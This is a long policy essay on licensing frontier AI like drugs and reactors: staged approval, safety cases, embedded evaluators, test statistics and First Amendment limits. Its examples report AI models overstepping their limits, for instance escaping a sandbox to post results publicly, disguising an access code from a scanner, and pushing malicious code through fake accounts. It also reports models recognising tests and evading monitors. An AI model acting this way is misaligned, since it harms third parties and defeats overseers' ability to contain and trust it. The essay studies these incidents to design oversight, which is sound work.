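Developers also decide how to present unwelcome results. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version expressed more doubt, putting the central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement,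 though not false, was more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

An AI regulator could require developers to register each test before running it and to file every result. The regulator would need staff who can judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to. The agreed protocol should set the method and the pass mark, but the exact tasks should stay secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

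### Permission in stages

A new drug is usually tested on a few dozen volunteers before thousands of patients, and a reactor builder on the two-step route needs a construction permit before an operating licence. Each stage limits the damage from a mistake while the applicant gathers evidence for the next. AI developers could likewise apply for permission in stages.

| Gate for AI | Nearest equivalent | What exists in 2026 |
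|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Reactor construction permit | OpenAI's guidelines on safety documents for training |
| Internal use | First human trials | OpenAI's review before staff use a model |
| Limited release | Large trials, or a reactor at low power | Early access for selected partners |
| General release | Drug approval, or a reactor at full power | OpenAI's review before release |
| Publishing the weights | None, since nobody can take them back | The developer's own decision |

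OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models off the internet because it thinks it cannot yet rely on their alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees start using a model in their work, it can access the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

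A limited stage proved useful earlier in the year, when OpenAI let some employees use a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. On one task, OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on Slack, a messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public website. On another task, it split an access code into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

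OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. The process resembles an FDA clinical hold on a drug trial, though OpenAI made the decision itself and this is its own account.

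Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. The first two gates are therefore important for catching misalignment, even though customers would never notice them.

On 10 September the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which Britain's medicines regulator set up, recommended "staged authorisation" for medical AI, a narrower category than frontier AI. Mills (2026), in *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*, compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. A new device would start under close supervision with tight limits, and the manufacturer would have to show that it was safe in real use before getting full authorisation.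 Monitoring would continue afterwards because an AI device's behaviour can change over time.

Limited release keeps the burden of proof on the manufacturer while letting some patients benefit early. It suits medicine well because a tool that reads scans in ten hospitals will do much the same job in a hundred. A general-purpose model is harder to test on a small scale, because a few hundred vetted companies won't use it in the same ways as the public and probably won't include anyone who wants to build a weapon. Limited release would therefore provide better evidence about accidents and unwanted behaviour than about deliberate misuse.

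### A written argument open to challenge

A reactor builder must explain its reasoning in a safety analysis report, which NRC staff question and opponents can contest. The equivalent for AI is a *safety case*, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument breaks this overall claim into smaller ones that people can check.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four such claims that Apollo will check at OpenAI. They are that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke models to do so, that models have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Writing the argument out this way shows which parts depend on others. For example, a record of no attempts during internal use is weak evidence if the monitors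 couldn't have detected one.

OpenAI treats safety cases more as a goal than as a finished practice. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November put part of this into practice. An internal advisory group can check the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outsider has a right to contest the safety argument before OpenAI decides.

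METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows what a challenge can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR agreed, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR also found that one of Anthropic's tests of how well models can conceal their actions left out important tricks, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models later used such tricks in real incidents.

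Both sides reached the same conclusion, but their disagreement about the reasons matters. A safety argument that relies on a model being weak no longer holds when the next model is stronger, so the regulator should ask for a new argument. One that relies on good safeguards may hold for longer.

A safety case can work as a licensing document only if someone outside the company can see the evidence and object before the decision, and the developer has to answer. Much of the evidence would be commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so a regulator could let a few vetted experts read it and publish their objections without the sensitive parts.

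### Inspectors on site

The NRC has resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and Anthropic cites a similar practice in banking, where supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has company equipment, workspace and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

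On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

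Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of its six-week visit. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the foundation's board will receive its findings in full.

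| | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | Almost the whole plant, without notice | The NRC withholds sensitive security details |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's risk team, but usually not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls in them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
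| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety-case documents | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |

Critics say OpenAI has not delivered the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The complaint about access to employees seems more serious, because an outsider often doesn't know which records to ask for until somebody inside mentions a problem.

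Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last point is right, and more access wouldn't change it. But METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that METR can still be useful. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, which METR carried out under older terms, but didn't.

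A regulator's inspectors would need a legal right of entry, a duty to report what they find, and pay that doesn't come from the company they inspect. The regulator should also rotate them regularly, as the NRC does. Someone must also act on what they find, which the NRC was slow to do at Davis-Besse. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December what governments could do to help, including how to pay evaluators and keep them independent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

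### Duties after approval and a power to withdraw it

The FDA monitors a drug after approval and can withdraw it. AI developers already have to report serious incidents under state and EU law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets these duties for models it has released and for some internal-only models that might evade human oversight.

Withdrawal could work better for AI than for drugs if the developer runs the model on its own computers. A recalled pill may stay in a bathroom cabinet, but Anthropic could cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The regulator would probably have to let customers switch to an older model, because otherwise a hospital, for example, could lose a system it relies on.

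A company can't stop a model quickly without preparation, even on its own computers. On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training exploited a flaw in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. A regulator could require developers to demonstrate such a control before approval and to retest it regularly.

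Promises to gather evidence after approval need firm deadlines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. The drug Makena stayed on sale for years after failing its follow-up trial. An AI developer would have a reason to supply the missing evidence on time if its permission to release a model otherwise expired on a fixed date.

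### Companies that will need approval again

Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval also affects how companies behave between applications. A drug company earns more from new products than old ones, partly because of patents, so its profits depend on future approvals. Those approvals may be more likely and come sooner if the regulator trusts the company.

The incentive could be strong for AI developers too, because they replace their best models so often. Suppose a developer could gain $200 million by hiding a bad test result and launching early. There is a 30% chance that the regulator finds out and spends an extra six months checking the next model, which would cost the developer $1 billion. The expected loss from hiding the result is

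0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million

so the developer does better by reporting it. If the only penalty were a fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California, the expected loss would be just $300,000. But if the chance of discovery fell to 10%, hiding the result would pay even under approval. The incentive therefore depends on inspectors and complete test records.

Since June 2026, American developers have had a reason to stay on good terms with officials who might hold back their next model. Because the government hasn't published a standard, developers may gain more from pleasing officials than from making models safe.

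Some companies will take risks even if they need a regulator's approval for future products. Merrell did, and it still supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors while the drug was unapproved. A start-up running out of money might do the same, as might a developer that expects its next model to decide the race with its rivals. A regulator would at least need to keep a record of how each company behaves. METR's pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026 could serve as a template, because it examined companies rather than single models and METR designed it to be repeated regularly, whether or not a release was coming.

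### An invented application

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Larch, and the law requires the company to prove the model is safe at each approval gate. All figures below are invented.

Before training, the company would submit a safety case covering containment, monitoring and emergency shutdown, and agree with the regulator on later tests. If nobody had tried the shutdown on a training run that large, the regulator would refuse permission until the company held a drill. If the regulator had to prove harm instead, training would go ahead, because the regulator could not prove that the untested shutdown would fail.

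The company next asks to let all its staff use Larch. The agreed tests include 400 simulated office jobs, and in three of them Larch deletes part of the log that records its actions. The disk is nearly full each time, and in its written reasoning Larch mentions only the need for space. It may have deleted the entries to free space or to hide something.

Before the tests, reviewers thought there was a 2% chance that a model trained this way would hide its actions from its developers. They think that such a model is five times as likely as a harmless one to produce these deletions. Multiplying the odds by five gives

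2/98 × 5 ≈ 0.10

which is a probability of about 9%. If the regulator must show that Larch is more likely than not to be misaligned, 9% is far too low. If the company must show that the chance is below 1%, 9% is far too high. To win, either side would need new evidence that is about ten times as likely if it is right as if it is wrong.

The company gives Larch a larger disk and runs another 400 jobs, and this time Larch deletes nothing. That is what a harmless model would do. A model that hid its actions as often as before would get through without a deletion only

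(1 − 3/400)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

of the time. The chance that Larch is misaligned would then be about 0.5%, and the company would meet the standard. But one reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a misaligned Larch would have recognised the repeat as a test and behaved well. In that case it would get through about 33% of the time, and the chance that Larch is misaligned is still about 3%.

The regulator rejects the company's request to let all staff use Larch, so the company makes a narrower one. 200 employees would use Larch for six months, and it would have no access to source code or to the systems that train later models. Its log would go to a computer it can't reach. Instead of trying to prove that Larch is aligned, the company now argues that it could do little if it were misaligned. The regulator accepts this safety case.

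Six months later the log shows no attempts to hide anything, and the monitors have caught nearly all the fake attempts that testers planted. The regulator allows release to selected customers on condition that the company reports incidents and finishes a study of longer jobs within a year. It refuses to let the company publish the weights, because outsiders could remove the restrictions and nobody could recall the copies.

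| Decision | Company must prove safety | Regulator must prove harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with an untested shutdown | Wait for a drill | Start |
| Internal use, after the deleted logs | 200 employees, with limited access | All staff |
| Release | Selected customers, after six months | Everyone, whenever the company is ready |
| Publishing the weights | Refused | The company's choice |

An emergency power with a lower standard of proof, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, might let a regulator suspend Larch for a few weeks based on a 9% chance of misalignment. The regulator would then have to find better evidence or let the company resume.

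Larch is still about 97% likely to be harmless, so the strict rule will probably just delay a useful model. If the delay costs $2 billion and prevents all the harm that a misaligned Larch would do, it is worthwhile on average only if that harm would exceed

$2 billion / 0.03 ≈ $67 billion

That seems unlikely for a model that answers customers' emails, but it might not be for one with access to the code that trains its successors.

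## Which features would not carry over to AI?

The regulator in the Larch example knew which model it was judging, saw every test and could stop the training. Drug regulators can assume most of this, but AI regulators can't. Carpenter and Ezell use the history of drug approval to identify conditions that make approval workable, and they doubt that frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
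|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule | Weights, instructions, tools and safeguards, all of which change |
| Identifiable firms | A known sponsor for each drug | A few large developers, and many firms that adapt their models |
| Measurable risks | Familiar harms and large samples | No settled measure of misalignment |
| Observable tests and development | Trials in hospitals, with notice to the FDA | Tests inside companies, training at large computing sites |
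| Enforceable bans | Doctors, pharmacies and insurers avoid unapproved drugs | Developers can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights |

They concluded in 2024 that the conditions might not exist yet but could develop, as they did for drugs over most of a century. They saw the greatest obstacles as enforcing the rules and, "perhaps most important", the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. Enforcement now looks easier, since a single Commerce Department order took two models off the market in June 2026, but measurement looks harder because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

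### A product that keeps changing

A drug's molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so every patient's experience adds to the evidence about one product. A developer can change how an AI model behaves by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions or giving it new tools, and customers can do much of this too. These changes make it hard for regulators to decide when a model has become a new product and which old test results still apply.

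The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they will have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

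The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows retraining to make the software faster if accuracy stays above a set level. A version that is 20% faster and just as accurate can go straight into use. A version for a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application because that change isn't in the plan.

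The FDA also tells manufacturers to compare each changed version with the original device. An AI regulator should copy this rule, because small losses add up. If each update could cut a safety score by 1% compared with the version before it, 20 updates could cut the score by

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A change plan could cover much of what a frontier developer does between major releases, such as making a model faster or tightening a filter, but it would not cover a much more capable successor. The FDA wants plans to list a few specific, testable changes within the device's intended use, but a developer often doesn't know what its next model will be able to do.

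In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It sets no policy, but it shows where the agency thinks its methods may fall short. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks how a device maker should detect that its supplier has altered the underlying model. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists the open question of what to do when a manufacturer can't specify future changes in advance. Frontier developers normally can't specify theirs either.

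The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

### A product without one intended use

The FDA judges whether a drug is safe for the uses on its label, but a single frontier model can summarise a contract, write software and advise a patient. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) noted that developers don't generally intend such models as medical devices, and that a vague intended use makes it hard to classify a device's risk.

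In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA proposes to evaluate the finished product that a doctor or patient uses, "not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). A *foundation model* is a general model that other firms build on. Its developer could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to cite, but the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted in Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually want a regulator that judges the general model, but the FDA has so far avoided doing that.

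Weighing total benefits against total risks can also give a bad answer when a product does many unrelated things. Suppose a model brings $19 billion in benefits from office work, while its hacking skills bring $1 billion in benefits and cause $5 billion in expected damage. The model has a net benefit of $15 billion, so it would be approved. But the developer could restrict the hacking skills and leave the public $4 billion better off.

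A regulator could instead judge each dangerous ability separately, against a fixed limit. Reactor law works somewhat like this, since a builder can't offset a weak safety case with the value of the electricity. The FDA's proposed grid for AI devices, which ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm an error would do, could help set the limits. The same model could then face light rules when it answers questions and strict ones when it runs a company's computer systems.

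### Finding the developers and their tests

A company can hardly sell a new drug in secret, because it needs hospitals to run trials, doctors to prescribe the drug and insurers to pay for it. An AI developer needs none of these, but it does need a great deal of computing power, which Carpenter and Ezell think could make development visible. Frontier training happens in large data centres, so a government could require their owners to report big training runs instead of relying on developers to do so.

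Watching the largest computing sites would reveal who reaches a dangerous ability first, but it could miss many of those who follow. If better techniques cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 4 × 10²³ in five. A small developer could then train it at a site that nobody watches. Modifying an existing model takes far less computing than that.

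Computing records also show little about how a model behaved in its tests. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of about 141,000 records missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

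Few drug companies could search their trials that thoroughly, so AI testing may be easier to audit in one respect. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover what its own model had done, and found out partly because an outside evaluator was due to see the files. A regulator would need enough staff to ask for such files regularly. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, whereas METR has six people at Anthropic.

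### What a clean test represents

Drug companies test a drug on people who have the disease, so the results apply at least roughly to later patients. Researchers also know many of the harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have established ways to measure the damage. Nobody can test a frontier model on a comparable sample of its future uses, because users will invent some of those uses after release and a few users will try to cause harm.

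Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, with financial stress tests. The stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest rules whenever somebody can imagine a world-ending disaster.

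The FDA's August paper has a good answer to the objection that a general model has too many uses to test. Medical boards don't examine doctors on every possible patient either. They set exams and then require supervised practice, and the FDA is considering a similar combination for generative AI. It might compare a device's performance with a typical clinician's, which makes sense when the software has a defined job that people also do. But exams are useful for doctors partly because long experience has shown how the results relate to doctors' later behavior, and nobody has that experience with a new model.

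Reactor engineers can't observe enough accidents either, so they combine the measured failure rates of parts. A developer could try the same for misalignment. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a model tries to disable its safeguards, and that each of two monitors misses 1% of attempts. If they miss independently, the chance of an unnoticed attempt is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million a year

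Testers can plant fake attempts to measure how often monitors miss them. But they have no data on how likely the model is to make a real attempt, and the monitors may fail together. If the second monitor misses 1% of all attempts but half of those that fool the first, the risk is 50 times as high as it would be if the two failed independently. A reactor's backup generators can also fail together, but they don't search for ways to do so, whereas a capable misaligned model might search for tricks that fool both monitors.

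### Tests that a model recognises

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model seriously misbehaves in fewer than one task in a million. Even at that limit, a service handling a billion tasks a day could have 1,000 failures daily. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. If each test cost $10, the total would be $30 million, which is about the price of a cheap pivotal drug trial and which a large developer could afford.

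However, the tests have to be independent. A developer might write 3,000 scenarios and use software to produce 1,000 variations of each. A model that passes one variation will probably pass similar ones, so the extra tests add less information. If the correlation between variations is 0.1, the usual statistical correction divides the number of tests by

1 + 999 × 0.1 ≈ 101

The 3 million tests are then worth only about 30,000 independent ones, which would limit the failure rate to about 1 in 10,000.

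The tests also have to resemble real use from the model's point of view. Let *q* be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose that it behaves well in all of those. Only the other tests can reveal a failure, so the number needed rises to

*n* = 3,000,000 / (1 − *q*)

| Share of tests recognised | Clean tests needed | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 million | $30 million |
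| 50% | 6 million | $60 million |
| 90% | 30 million | $300 million |
| 99% | 300 million | $3 billion |
| All | No number is enough | – |

Nobody knows *q* for a given model. Testers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably in a test, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Estimates of *q* based on written reasoning may therefore be too low.

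If reviewers think that *q* might be 1, more tests eventually stop helping. Suppose they see a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and a 20% chance that a model with such aims would recognise every test. Even an unlimited number of clean tests would leave the chance of dangerous aims at

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 2.2%

To get below that, the developer would need another kind of evidence, such as records of real use or a reliable way to read the model's internal workings.

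### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered that some of its tests had gone badly wrong. One was a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tested models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

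In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the exercise in a simulation, which they describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 would therefore have passed a written exam on that point. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, but the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

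Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer might want to excuse such behaviour because the model knew that nobody could get hurt, but Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing while attacking a real person's project. A failed test can therefore count heavily against a model, even though a pass may be weak evidence in its favour.

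Better results from newer models are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on a replica of a different incident, one of the four it had disclosed itself, in which Mythos 5 had gained access to a real system. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates that concerned the company. They took those actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the results meant for the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models also did better in follow-up tests on the AISI incident, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

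Testers could try to settle this by removing the clues that give a simulation away. If the improvement comes from training, it should persist as the clues disappear. Until somebody shows that it does, a developer couldn't rely on the better results to prove its model safe, but a regulator with the burden of proving the model unsafe would still have to answer them.

### An outsider's opinion of a low-risk claim

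METR had to make this kind of judgement in its October review of Anthropic's risk report. It agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were weak, but only as a best guess. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

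If Anthropic had been applying for permission, the result would have depended on the standard of proof. METR's best guess would have helped if the company had to show only that catastrophe was unlikely, but METR's opinion of the evidence would have been a reason to refuse if the law required confidence that the models were not misaligned. Under the more lenient standard, the public would be relying on the models being too weak to do much damage. Testers can check a model's capabilities more easily than its aims, but a model might deliberately do badly on the tests.

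### Harm to people who never agreed to it

Drug trials harm people too, but usually those people have consented and are being monitored by doctors, whereas the software maintainer in AISI's case had not consented. Willison, a software developer, found it entirely unsurprising that models attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. A law requiring tests of dangerous abilities would lead to more tests of this kind, so it would also have to regulate the testers. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests and has strengthened its containment and monitoring.

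An unreleased model can also do damage when no one is testing it. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, a drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf with little risk that someone will steal and use it. A thief who copies an unreleased model's weights can use the model immediately.

After a drug is released, most of its risk falls on the patients who hope to benefit from it. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model can hurt people who have never used the model, so warning labels and user consent offer them little protection. Reactors are a closer comparison, because their neighbours share the danger. But the NRC's safety goals cover people within one mile or ten miles of a plant, and an AI model has no equivalent boundary. A regulator would have to consider people everywhere, most of whom have no vote in the country that licenses the model.

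### Copies that nobody can recall

Drug approval relies on being able to correct mistakes later. In the corrected data on FDA deadlines, about one approved drug in 13 turned out to have severe safety problems. If an AI regulator approved faulty models at the same rate, developers could fix or withdraw the ones they hosted, but not those whose weights they had published.

Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers study it and means users don't depend on one company. A regulator could allow publication but require a waiting period, during which the developer offers the model only as a service. If half of the model's undiscovered serious problems came to light in each six-month period, a year's wait would expose three-quarters of the original total before publication. The wait would miss problems that appear only after somebody modifies the weights, so the developer would also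 have to test modified versions.

Requiring developers to prove safety before release is most useful, but also least reliable, for models whose weights will be published, because the regulator has to be right the first time. No recall or ban could undo a mistaken approval.

### Reviews slower than releases

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, was offering Mythos 5 by June, and had reported results for Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. If a developer finished a new model every three months and each review took 180 days, as at the FDA, two models would always be awaiting a decision. If each review took 18 months, as at the NRC, there would be six. AISI published its explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October, about six weeks after Anthropic reported the Mythos 5.1 results.

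Delay might make people less safe. If Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5, holding it back for six months would leave customers using the worse model.

AI reviews don't have to take as long as drug reviews. Patients need months or years to get better or worse, while a developer with enough computers can run millions of tests in days. Officials could start work during training, and change plans could keep routine updates out of the review queue. Understanding a strange result would still take time. AISI spent about three months on one incident, which Anthropic also investigated. A regulator could allow limited use while it investigated, as Larch's regulator did, but under a fixed deadline it would be tempted to accept the most convenient explanation.

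### Developers abroad

The FDA can protect Americans from a foreign drug by keeping it out of pharmacies. Blocking a foreign AI model protects them much less, because somebody abroad can still use it against American targets. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement on rules is far more necessary for AI than for medicine. Strict rules in one country could also push laboratories and data centres into others.

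Refusing a domestic release can still delay wide access to dangerous capabilities. Suppose an American model has dangerous hacking skills, and a foreign developer nine months behind publishes the weights of its own model. The refusal would delay wide access to those skills by nine months at most. Software companies could use that time to fix security flaws, especially if the American developer gave them early access to its model.

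Foreign competition is a weaker argument against refusing approval when the concern is misalignment. If an American regulator blocks a model because of its hacking skills, a foreign developer can supply a model with the same skills, so the refusal achieves less. But if the concern is that an American model might act against its own developer, blocking it removes that danger whatever other countries do. However, a less careful foreign developer may then take the lead with a model that is no safer.

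Competition doesn't always weaken rules. European countries long had looser drug standards than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved towards the American approach rather than the reverse. A foreign AI company that wants American customers would have a similar reason to meet American standards. But a state-backed laboratory or a developer that gives its model away may not need American customers.

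## Could a government lawfully and fairly make AI developers prove safety first?

American drug makers and reactor builders must persuade an agency that their product is safe before they can sell a drug or build a reactor. If releasing an AI model counts as speech, the Constitution may instead require the government to justify blocking the release, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people ask permission before they speak or publish.

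### Film censorship in Maryland

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required a licence for every film except newsreels, and its censors could refuse any film they thought obscene or likely to corrupt morals or incite crime. Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it to the censors. The state convicted him, though it admitted that it would have licensed the film.

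The Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Justice Brennan, who four years earlier had let the Atomic Energy Commission postpone its full safety finding on Fermi 1, was much stricter with censors. He wrote that a state could still make an exhibitor submit a film in advance, but the censor had to prove that the Constitution didn't protect it. The censor had to issue a licence or go to court within a short fixed period, and the court had to rule promptly. Maryland's board had no deadline, and exhibitors had to sue to challenge a refusal. The only appeal with a recorded length took six months.

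Brennan thought that censors, whose job is to censor, would care less about free expression than judges would. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. He also thought that a cinema owner might have too little at stake in one film to fight a long case, so the censor's decision would often be final. This second concern doesn't apply well to a large AI developer, which can afford lawyers, but it could apply to a researcher who wants to publish a small model's weights.

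Maryland rewrote its law and kept censoring films until 1981, according to MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)*. Exhibitors still had to submit their films, but the state now had the burden of persuasion.

### Are model weights speech?

*Freedman* matters for AI only if an approval rule restrains speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software, model weights or model outputs are speech.

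The closest precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project. Federal law treated encryption as a weapon, so he needed a licence to publish the program. In 1999 an appeals court sided with him because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. The ruling did not cover object code, the version that a machine runs, and it doesn't bind other courts.

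Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, but not its weights. Engineers write algorithms and discuss them with each other, but people can't read trillions of weights and don't use them to communicate.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) comes close to the opposite conclusion. An algorithm is a set of instructions, and courts have given governments some freedom to restrict instructions for crimes such as tax evasion. Paradis argues that weights are instead data representing a huge body of writing that people have selected and arranged. People can't read weights directly, but they can't read the marks on a CD either, and those marks still encode protected speech. Paradis also thinks that weights express a point of view,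 because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts.

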